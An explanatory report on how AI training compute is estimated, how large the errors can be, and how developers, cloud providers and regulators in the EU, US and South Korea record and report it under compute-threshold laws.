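# Reporting and verifying AI training compute between developers and cloud providers: costs, errors and shared ledgers

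## What is training compute, and who holds records of it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union and elsewhere use it to decide which developers face extra duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities. Most developers rent the machines they train on from a cloud provider, a company that rents out data-centre computing. The developer therefore usually has records of what it ran, and the cloud provider has records of which machines it supplied and for how long. Regulators mostly see only the developer's figure for training compute.

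### Training runs and operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, computers feed the model trillions of small pieces of text, called tokens, measure how badly it predicts each next token, and adjust the parameters to improve the predictions. The first and largest training run is called pre-training. The developer then refines the model for particular uses in smaller runs, called fine-tuning. Answering users' questions, called inference, also takes computation but does not change the parameters.

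Almost all of this work consists of multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. That figure assumes the chip runs at its theoretical peak all week, but in practice chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share of peak speed that a training run achieves is called its utilisation.

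In an invented example, the "sample run", a developer rents a cluster of 16,384 chips for 70 days. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. The developer trains for 60 of those days at 40% utilisation, which uses about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The cloud provider's bill lists about 27.5 million accelerator-hours for the 70 days, where one accelerator-hour is one AI chip rented for one hour, but it doesn't list the FLOP used.

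### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, because it has to plan its chips and schedule before training starts. Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct than regulating them by compute, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, or even after releasing it.

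The estimate is informative because of scaling laws, which are observed regularities linking more training compute to lower prediction error. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models tend to pose greater risk. They also note that the number of operations is easy to calculate, and that a developer that reduces it to escape a rule will generally end up with a weaker model. They add that a threshold mostly spares small firms, because large amounts of compute are expensive, and that an outsider such as the cloud provider can potentially check the total without seeing the developer's code.

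The main weakness of training compute as a measure of ability is that models also improve for other reasons. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used in pre-training (14% in the largest case they knew of). If those estimates are right, a model pre-trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP could match one pre-trained with 2 × 10^25 and still fall below the EU threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, concludes that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened. It cites models that compute for longer before answering, training data written by other models, and self-play, where a model learns from its own attempts.

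*Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold laws and found that none attaches a duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a measure that would include it, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. But inference compute depends on how people use a model, which nobody knows before release, so the combined measure would lose much of what made compute attractive to lawmakers.

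These objections seem strong against using compute to measure danger, but much weaker against using it as a first filter. Heim and Koessler defend only the filter. They argue that a large total should trigger notification and testing, and that the test results should then determine what safeguards the model needs. Erben and colleagues would set the threshold to capture roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on criteria other than compute.

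The same changes in training make it harder to say which operations belong in the total. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting all computation that directly updates the parameters, with listed exceptions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) go further and include operations used to generate private training data with another model, even when the developer discards most of that data. Generating text is inference, so a cloud provider that monitors its machines from outside may be unable to tell whether a given block of inference counts toward the total.

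### Three parties and their records

The table sets out what the developer, the cloud provider and the regulator each typically hold.

| Holder | Record | Contents | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training logs and settings | Model size, tokens processed, chips in use, speed, interruptions, purpose of each job | No outside check; sometimes no complete total |
| Cloud provider | Bills | Customer, type and number of machines, hours rented | How hard the chips worked, and on what |
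| Cloud provider | Machine monitoring | Power draw, network traffic, sometimes chip utilisation | Code, data, purpose of the work, anything run elsewhere |
| Regulator | The developer's filing | An estimate in FLOP, with whatever explanation the developer supplies | The logs and bills behind the estimate |

Only the developer can see all the compute used to train a model. If it splits training between cloud providers, each provider has records of only its own share. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute they use in training. A model can draw on many separate jobs, and the developer's engineers have little reason to add them up unless someone asks. The Commission's guidelines allow for this by letting developers choose their own method and accepting an overall error margin of 30%, though developers are expected to document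 their assumptions.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the best description of the records cloud providers hold. It draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on interviews with six of them. All the billing data it describes already exists, and a customer can hardly falsify it. Providers also monitor power consumption and traffic between machines to keep their clusters running properly, and some measure how busy each chip is. By design, providers typically do not inspect or keep the customer's code and data.

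A bill can therefore give little more than an upper bound on training compute. If every chip in the sample run had worked at its peak for all 70 days, the cluster would have performed about 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times what the training actually used. For a closer estimate, the cloud provider needs utilisation readings and must know which hours went to training.

Regulators have the least information about training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it examined rely on figures reported by developers and have no independent technical means of checking them.

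### Renting, reserving and owning

The usefulness of a second record depends on how the developer obtains its chips. The simplest arrangement is renting on demand, where the customer switches machines on when it needs them and the cloud provider charges for periods as short as seconds. These bills follow use fairly closely, because a customer that leaves machines idle wastes money. For large training runs, developers usually want thousands of linked chips at once, and they reserve them in advance.

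Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed its contracts in October 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and they are probably the most detailed public example of how large these reservations have become. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036 and at least $114.5 billion to Google between April 2026 and July 2033. It owes both minimums whether or not it uses the machines. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus, reported that about 80% of spending either could not be cancelled or was owed "regardless of usage".

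Payment under such a contract is not evidence that any chip was used, so training compute can't be read off the invoice. Some other contracts provide slightly more evidence. Nscale, a smaller supplier, bills Anthropic only as it delivers capacity and Anthropic accepts it, which at least shows that the machines existed. Anthropic also buys more expensive short-term capacity when demand exceeds its reservations, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that this cost $5.0 billion in one quarter.

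The invoices also don't separate training from other uses. According to its prospectus, Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware estimates that of roughly $8.9 billion spent on compute in the first half of 2026, at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use together. A supplier could not work out from its own accounts how much of that went to training any particular model. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to assign work to four families of chips across its suppliers, so the hours spent training one model may be recorded in several companies' books.

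Other developers have their own data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names Meta, Google and Amazon as companies large enough to own their compute, while most developers rent. When Google trains a model on its own chips, no outside company bills it for the compute. Google may well keep internal accounts and detailed monitoring records, but the same management controls both.

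SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes, and also rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic under deals worth up to $120.5 billion. If Anthropic trains a model on those chips, both it and SpaceX hold records of the run, but a run by xAI on identical chips in the same building would have no independent second record. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight rules should cover internal use, so that a company cannot avoid them by not calling itself a customer. That would close a legal gap, but SpaceX's record of an xAI run would still not be independent.

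Some arrangements fall in between. Forlini reports that Anthropic is moving towards dedicated data centres under a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure the sites and power and manage the facilities. This is still mostly leasing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports $482 million of spending on property and equipment in half a year, compared with $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun. Whether a landlord would hold useful records depends on who operates the chips. If the tenant does, the landlord might have little beyond electricity readings.

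When a developer's cloud provider is a separate company, it may also be a competitor, which gives the developer a commercial reason to show it as little as possible. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic, and Forlini notes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that they may "gain insight" into its business.

### When two records disagree

In bilateral reporting, the developer and the cloud provider each record the same compute use, and someone compares the two records. Reconciliation is the work of matching the records and explaining their differences. The mismatch rate is the share of paired records that disagree by more than an agreed tolerance. If 100 runs produce 100 pairs and 8 pairs differ by more than the tolerance, the mismatch rate is 8%.

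A developer and a cloud provider may report different figures because of an honest error, a difference in definitions or a deliberately false report. Suppose the cloud provider can measure the sample run exactly, at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer has lost a week of logs and reports 3.0 × 10^25, that is an honest error. If the developer instead reports the training correctly but spent the remaining ten days of the rental testing the finished model at the same utilisation, the cloud provider's total for the whole rental would be about 4.0 × 10^25. Both figures would be right under different definitions, because the Commission's guidelines let developers leave out such testing. If the developer reports 0.9 × 10^25 to stay below the EU threshold, the report is deliberately false.

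People can get very different totals from the same document without miscounting or lying, because they define what they are counting differently. Forlini used Anthropic's October prospectus to put its future commitments at $542–567 billion, while Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got $782–807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that an estimate at the top of that range mixes firm commitments with potential spending. An amended prospectus then gave $895.4 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

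The cause of a gap cannot be determined from its size either. With a tolerance of 30%, the lost week and the ten days of testing would both pass as matches, and the report of 0.9 × 10^25 would fail. But a developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 0.95 × 10^25 would also pass, with a gap of only 16%, and would have avoided the threshold.

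## What must developers and cloud providers report today?

As of December 2026, laws with compute thresholds place almost all reporting duties on developers. None of the laws in the table below provides for a regulator to routinely compare a developer's figure for training compute with its cloud provider's records. California, whose approach New York and Illinois have largely followed, doesn't collect a figure. A developer there uses its own estimate of training compute to decide whether the law applies to it.

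| Law | Who has duties | What they file or publish | When | Second record of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, with supporting information | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of knowing the model will cross it | None required |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models, except some open ones | Technical documentation, including training compute | When the AI Office or a national authority asks | None required |
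| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for large companies | Safety information to the public; incident reports to the state | At a model's release; within 15 days of most incidents | No figure to compare |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | From 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Much the same as California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers | Enacted in July 2026 | Audit covers compliance |
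| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Operators of systems at or above 10^26 FLOP that meet further criteria | Results of safety measures, to the science ministry | Since 22 January 2026 | No known check |

### The European Union

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Article 52 requires the developer, which the Act calls the model's provider, to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The notice must contain enough information to show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means an estimate of training compute. In the same notice, the developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute.

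Because developers plan their chips and schedule in advance, the deadline can fall before training starts. The sample run would pass 10^25 FLOP on its 18th day, and its developer would have expected this, because the total would stay under 10^25 only if utilisation fell below about 12%. The first figure the Commission receives is therefore likely to be a forecast, and the cloud provider may then have only a reservation to compare it with.

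The figure for the finished model goes into the technical documentation that Article 53 requires. Under Annex XI of the Act, this documentation must include the compute used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The duty covers far more models than Article 52 does, since the Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Open models under a free licence are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The developer keeps the documentation itself and has to produce it only at the request of a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

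A company that modifies someone else's model can also take on a developer's duties. The guidelines set the threshold for the modification's compute at a third of the compute used to train the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine them for incorrect or misleading answers as well as for missing ones. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

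The Commission could presumably use Article 91 to ask a developer for its cloud invoices, but it could not ask the cloud provider, because the article covers only the model's developer. The invoices would then come from the company whose figure they are supposed to check. That is weaker evidence than invoices from the provider, although forging an invoice is much riskier than choosing a convenient estimate.

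It is harder for the Commission to check a developer that never sends a notice because it believes, or pretends to believe, that it stayed just below the threshold. Under the Act, an independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model it suspects of qualifying, and the Commission can then designate the model without a notice. But the panel would mostly have to start from public information and its own estimates. The cloud provider might have better information, but it has no duty to share it with the panel or the Commission.

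### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. The sample run would fall below California's threshold, and the same cluster would need about 177 days of training at 40% utilisation to reach it.

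The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described two levels of duty in its analysis of the bill. A developer that crosses the compute threshold must publish a short transparency report, and one that also has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. The statute requires the short report to include details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, but not its training compute.

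Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the usual deadline as 15 days and the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. The penalty is small compared with the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations.

California calls its approach "trust but verify". As Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026), companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check their claims. That could work for claims about safety tests. It works less well for deciding who is covered, because a developer that decides it is below 10^26 operations makes no claim that anyone could check. This probably matters little for the largest developers, which are well known to be above the threshold, but it matters more for a mid-sized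 company close to it.

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the Act, originally quite different, closely into line with California's law. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's law, unlike California's, exempts universities doing research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state. New York also differs in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident. KPMG gives the law's start date as 1 January 2027, so none of these duties applied in December 2026.

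Illinois requires large developers to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year, KPMG reports. California and New York have no such requirement. An auditor checking whether a model was above the threshold could ask to compare the developer's logs with its cloud bills. But a compliance audit mainly tests whether a company does what its safety framework promises, and a developer large enough to need one is unlikely to dispute that the law applies to it.

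CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the California and New York laws bind only model developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill, also covered companies that supply compute. It would have required operators of computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, ask whether the customer intended to do so, and keep records. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which the legislature passed a year later, did not include the duty on compute suppliers.

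### South Korea

South Korea also has a compute threshold, which Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) puts at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Operators of systems above it can face duties to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. The AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

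ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a model must meet several criteria besides compute, including that it represents state-of-the-art technology. A developer could report 2 × 10^26 FLOP and still argue that its model is no longer advanced enough to count. In the EU, by contrast, the compute figure creates a presumption that the developer has to rebut.

Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice under which operators submit the results of their safety measures to the government. These results cover how operators manage risk, and the published summaries describe no role for cloud providers in confirming the compute figure.

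### Two American proposals from 2024

The United States came closest to collecting records from both developers and cloud providers in 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers, owners of large computing clusters, and cloud providers with foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed two rules to carry out these instructions.

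The proposal for developers and cluster owners appeared in the Federal Register (2024) in September. It covered training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. Companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. Developers would have described their training, security measures and safety test results, and cluster owners would have given each cluster's location and total computing power. The sample cluster's peak speed of 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second would have been about a sixth of the reporting threshold.

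Some companies had already answered similar questions in a mandatory survey, which the bureau sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most capable models. The quarterly reports would have kept those answers up to date. A company that no longer met the criteria would still have had to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

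The proposal for cloud providers came out earlier, in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to tell the Commerce Department when they knew that a foreign customer's purchase could allow it to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to report such customers through the American provider. The reports would have included an estimate of the operations used in the training run, so providers would have had to produce their own compute figures.

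President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and the quarterly reports never began. The cloud proposal's reports on training runs also rested on that order, but its identity checks rested on one Trump signed in January 2021, so the government could still revive the checks without a new order. Neither part of the proposal appears to have become a final rule.

Even together, the two proposals would rarely have produced reports from both the developer and the cloud provider on the same run. If an American developer trained on an American cloud, the developer would have reported the training, but the cloud provider would have reported only the cluster. A foreign developer on that cloud would have appeared in the provider's report but would usually have had no duty to file its own. The cluster reports would still have shown the department where a run above the threshold was possible.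 At 40% utilisation, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second takes about 29 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Duties on cloud providers

Any duty now in force on American cloud providers most likely comes from export control law, which restricts who may receive advanced chips. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a company may need a licence if it supplies chips, or cloud access to them, knowing that a customer based in China will use them to train models for weapons or military intelligence. The warning gives cloud providers a strong reason to investigate their customers, but it doesn't require them to report regularly how much compute those customers use.

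The version of the Remote Access Security Act that the House passed in January 2026 would go further by letting the Commerce Department control remote access to chips as it already controls physical exports. The department could then require licences for some cloud customers and attach reporting conditions to those licences. Individual licences for chip exports can already carry conditions, and the government generally keeps licensing information confidential, so some cloud providers may be reporting on particular customers or data centres without the public knowing. Such reporting would be an exception to the pattern in the table, though probably not a routine check of any developer's training compute.

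*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill, following allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, had helped provide restricted Nvidia chips to China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on whether he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. Even a perfect count would show only where the chips were, not what anyone had trained on them.

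Data-centre operators do have to report some physical measurements. In the EU, operators of all but the smallest data centres file yearly figures on energy and water use. A bill in the US Congress would require similar annual reports to the Environmental Protection Agency from AI data centres above 50 megawatts (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). If each chip in the sample cluster draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the whole cluster draws about 25 megawatts, so the bill would cover it only as part of a larger site. That site's annual total would combine the sample run with everything else in the building.

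### Bills and voluntary commitments

No U.S. federal law sets a compute threshold for AI developers, but three bills would create a regulator for the most advanced models. Of these, the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published text. Its July 2026 version (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) uses the same 10^26 threshold as California and counts fine-tuning and other substantial modifications towards it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on that version, notes that the basic duties would apply from the day a developer crosses the threshold, even if it has no revenue.

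Larger developers would also have to commission yearly audits, and the largest would need continuing assessments by a licensed outside organisation. The bill defines size partly by spending. A developer counts as large if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The spending requirement would be easier to verify than the compute threshold because auditors are used to checking spending against suppliers' invoices. But the bill counts all of a company's spending on AI development, so it is hard to tell from the total how much went into any single model.

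According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, if the operator also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The sample run used about 23.6 million accelerator-hours over 60 days, so it would exceed the cost threshold at any price above about $4.24 per accelerator-hour. A cloud provider's records would be very helpful in applying this test because they show hours directly. However, the same run could be covered one year and exempt the next because rental prices had fallen.

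King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a bill from Senator Warner that defines a frontier model by what it can do rather than by the compute used to train it. If Congress adopted that definition, a developer's compute figure and any second record of it would matter much less in law.

The other two main proposals are Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced the SAFE AI Act in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues compare both proposals with a revised FRONTIER Act. MONITOR would require official approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to test it. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies. The duties Hashim and colleagues describe fall on developers,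 although Congress could still add a clause on cloud providers to any of the three.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, including internal and external safety audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The auditor is to monitor model safety, and the milestones the White House announced do not include any check on training compute.

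The SAFE AI bill might eventually create more demand for compute records than any of these measures. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the "inputs" to developing them. Compute is the most obvious input to limit. To enforce a compute limit, CAISI would need compute figures during training, and a developer close to its limit would have a strong reason to underreport. Most of the bill's provisions would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

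## How is a training run turned into a number, and how wrong can the number be?

A developer can calculate its training compute in two ways. The hardware method uses the number of chips, their peak speed, how long they ran and their utilization. The parameter method uses the model's parameter count and the number of tokens it processed. On the sample run the two methods agree to within about 1%, but outsiders who apply both to real models often find a larger gap, sometimes around twofold. People also disagree about which operations to count, and near a legal threshold this can matter more than any arithmetic error.

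### The hardware method

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives the hardware method as a single multiplication:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is C = N × L × H × U, where C is in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average utilisation. The sample run uses 16,384 chips for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. The cluster could have performed 8.49 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed, so at 40% utilisation it performed 3.40 × 10^25 FLOP.

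If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. If the cluster contains different types of chip, the developer uses their average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

The developer's job records show how many chips ran and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes the chips' peak speed, but utilisation is harder to establish. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, describes a rough version of the method that multiplies chip-days by peak speed and ignores utilisation. For the sample run, this gives 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the better estimate. The Forum suggests such methods mainly for initially identifying models that might be near a threshold.

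### The parameter method

The parameter method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Two of these occur in the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction. The chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total.

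In the backward pass, the chip works out how to change the model to reduce its error. This takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. Together they add 4 FLOP per parameter per token to the forward pass's 2, for a total of 6.

Each token in the sample run therefore takes 6 × 400 billion, or 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP. Multiplying by 14 trillion tokens gives 3.36 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1% below the hardware estimate.

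This close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Erben and colleagues define utilisation as the number of tokens a cluster processes each second divided by the most it could process. A developer that measures utilisation this way has to convert tokens into FLOP, usually with the same factor of 6. The sample run processes about 2.7 million tokens per second, which takes 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or 39.6% of the cluster's peak. The entire gap between the two estimates comes from rounding 39.6% up to 40%. If the developer's token count is wrong, both estimates will be wrong by the same proportion and will still agree.

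Experts disagree on which method to use. The Frontier Model Forum considers counting from the model's design more precise. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, also prefers it when the details are public, because hardware estimates typically need assumptions. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it is simple, covers any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. The disagreement is probably partly about who does the counting, since Epoch AI works from public information and often has to guess utilisation, while a developer can measure it.

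### When the parameter formula fails

The formula assumes a dense model, in which every token passes through every parameter. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some parameters, and only these active parameters should count. If the sample model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training would take 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. The European Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for some dense models. A developer that missed this restriction would overstate the compute for this model tenfold.

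Long texts add work that the formula leaves out, because the model compares each token with others in the same text. The effect has been small so far. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of training on texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues report that the simple estimate for that model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is about 6% below a detailed estimate of 4.06 × 10^25. They advise using a detailed formula if developers start to train mainly on texts longer than 100,000 tokens.

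The European Commission includes a check for this problem in a footnote, but the check seems wrong. It allows the simple formula when the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the input's length in tokens. A model with a billion parameters would pass with any input much shorter than 12 billion tokens, so no real model would fail. The check should probably replace the number of parameters with the model's width, which is the far smaller number of values it holds for each token.

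Developers also have to count a token each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. Its total was about 10 trillion training tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Counting the dataset only once would give about 10^21 FLOP.

The formula is least reliable for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives scores for them and learns from the scores. Writing a token takes a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another 6. If the developer trains on one token in ten, writing takes 20 FLOP per parameter for every 6 of training, and 6 × P × D leaves out the writing. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues give figures of about 5.4 × 10^13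 FLOP for choosing each move and about 10^11 for training on it, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the computation.

Tokens are also harder to count in reinforcement learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts both the prompts and the answers, since the model processes both. But the training logs recorded answer-token counts only at every tenth update, so the total is an estimate.

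### How far the inputs move the answer

Each percentage point of utilisation adds about 0.085 × 10^25 FLOP to the sample run's total. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, which puts the total between 1.7 × 10^25 and 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who knew only the chips and the dates would therefore have a threefold range, all of it above the EU threshold.

When a model is closer to a threshold, the assumed utilisation can determine whether the estimate crosses it. Another of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets about 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP before rounding, just above the threshold for general-purpose models. At 45% utilisation, the estimate would be 0.97 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the threshold.

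Developers sometimes estimate one model's training compute using utilisation measured on another. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, follows the Commission's hardware formula and lists the compute for each training stage. Its estimates for the large model draw partly on utilisation measured while training the small one. This is reasonable when better data is missing, but larger models often run differently across their chips, so the estimates depend partly on the assumption that utilisation was similar.

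A developer can also miscalculate training compute by using a chip's peak speed for the wrong numerical precision. Chips can store each number in 16 bits or in 8, and their peak speed is roughly twice as high at 8 bits. If the developer trained the sample run in 16 bits but used the 8-bit speed from the chip's datasheet, it would report 6.8 × 10^25 operations, twice the correct figure. Switching the run itself to 8 bits would not change its training compute, because the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. At 40% of the higher peak speed, the run would finish in about 30 days.

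A developer may be unable to separate jobs that run at different precisions on the same chip. In that case, Erben and colleagues recommend using the chip's peak speed for the lowest precision. This method will rarely understate the total, but it could nearly double the estimate for a run that was mostly in 16-bit precision.

For experimental models that store most parameters in a single bit, they suggest that the factor of 6 could fall to about 0.16. This would lower the sample run's total to 9 × 10^23 FLOP. They reach 0.16 by comparing the energy that operations use, which seems inconsistent with counting every operation equally. Most of the saving comes from replacing multiplications with additions, which use less energy but still count as operations.

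Restarts usually matter less. Chips failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%. A larger setback would be more visible. If the developer in the sample run had to return to a copy of the model saved six days earlier, training would take 66 days and the hardware method would give 3.74 × 10^25 FLOP. The parameter method would still give 3.36 × 10^25 if the developer counted only the tokens that went into the final model.

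Neither the Commission nor the Forum directly addresses work lost this way. The Forum's rule against counting discarded versions of a model seems to exclude the six days, and a developer could reasonably read the Commission's exceptions the same way. Either way, the developer would need to record the restart to explain the gap.

Developers can also overstate compute by ignoring idle time. If the sample cluster achieves 44% utilisation while it is working but is idle for 9% of the 60 days, its average utilisation is 40%. A developer that multiplies 44% by the full 60 days would report 3.7 × 10^25, about 10% too much.

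### Published error figures

The European Commission allows a 30% margin either side of the reported figure and relies on the developer's best judgement that the estimate is that accurate. If a developer reports 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be between 2.4 × 10^25 and 4.4 × 10^25 within that margin. If the reported figure is between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true total could be above or below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

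The Commission explains the margin by pointing to practical difficulties, such as making an estimate before training has finished, but it doesn't cite measurements of how wrong developers' estimates have been. Because the standard is best judgement, an honest forecast that turned out 40% too low would not necessarily violate it.

The best published data compares the two methods with each other. Erben and colleagues applied both to 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough detail. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The study also cites earlier work by Epoch AI which found that the methods typically agree and differ by at most a factor of 2, but the average and standard deviation across the 23 models suggest that a few of them probably had larger gaps.

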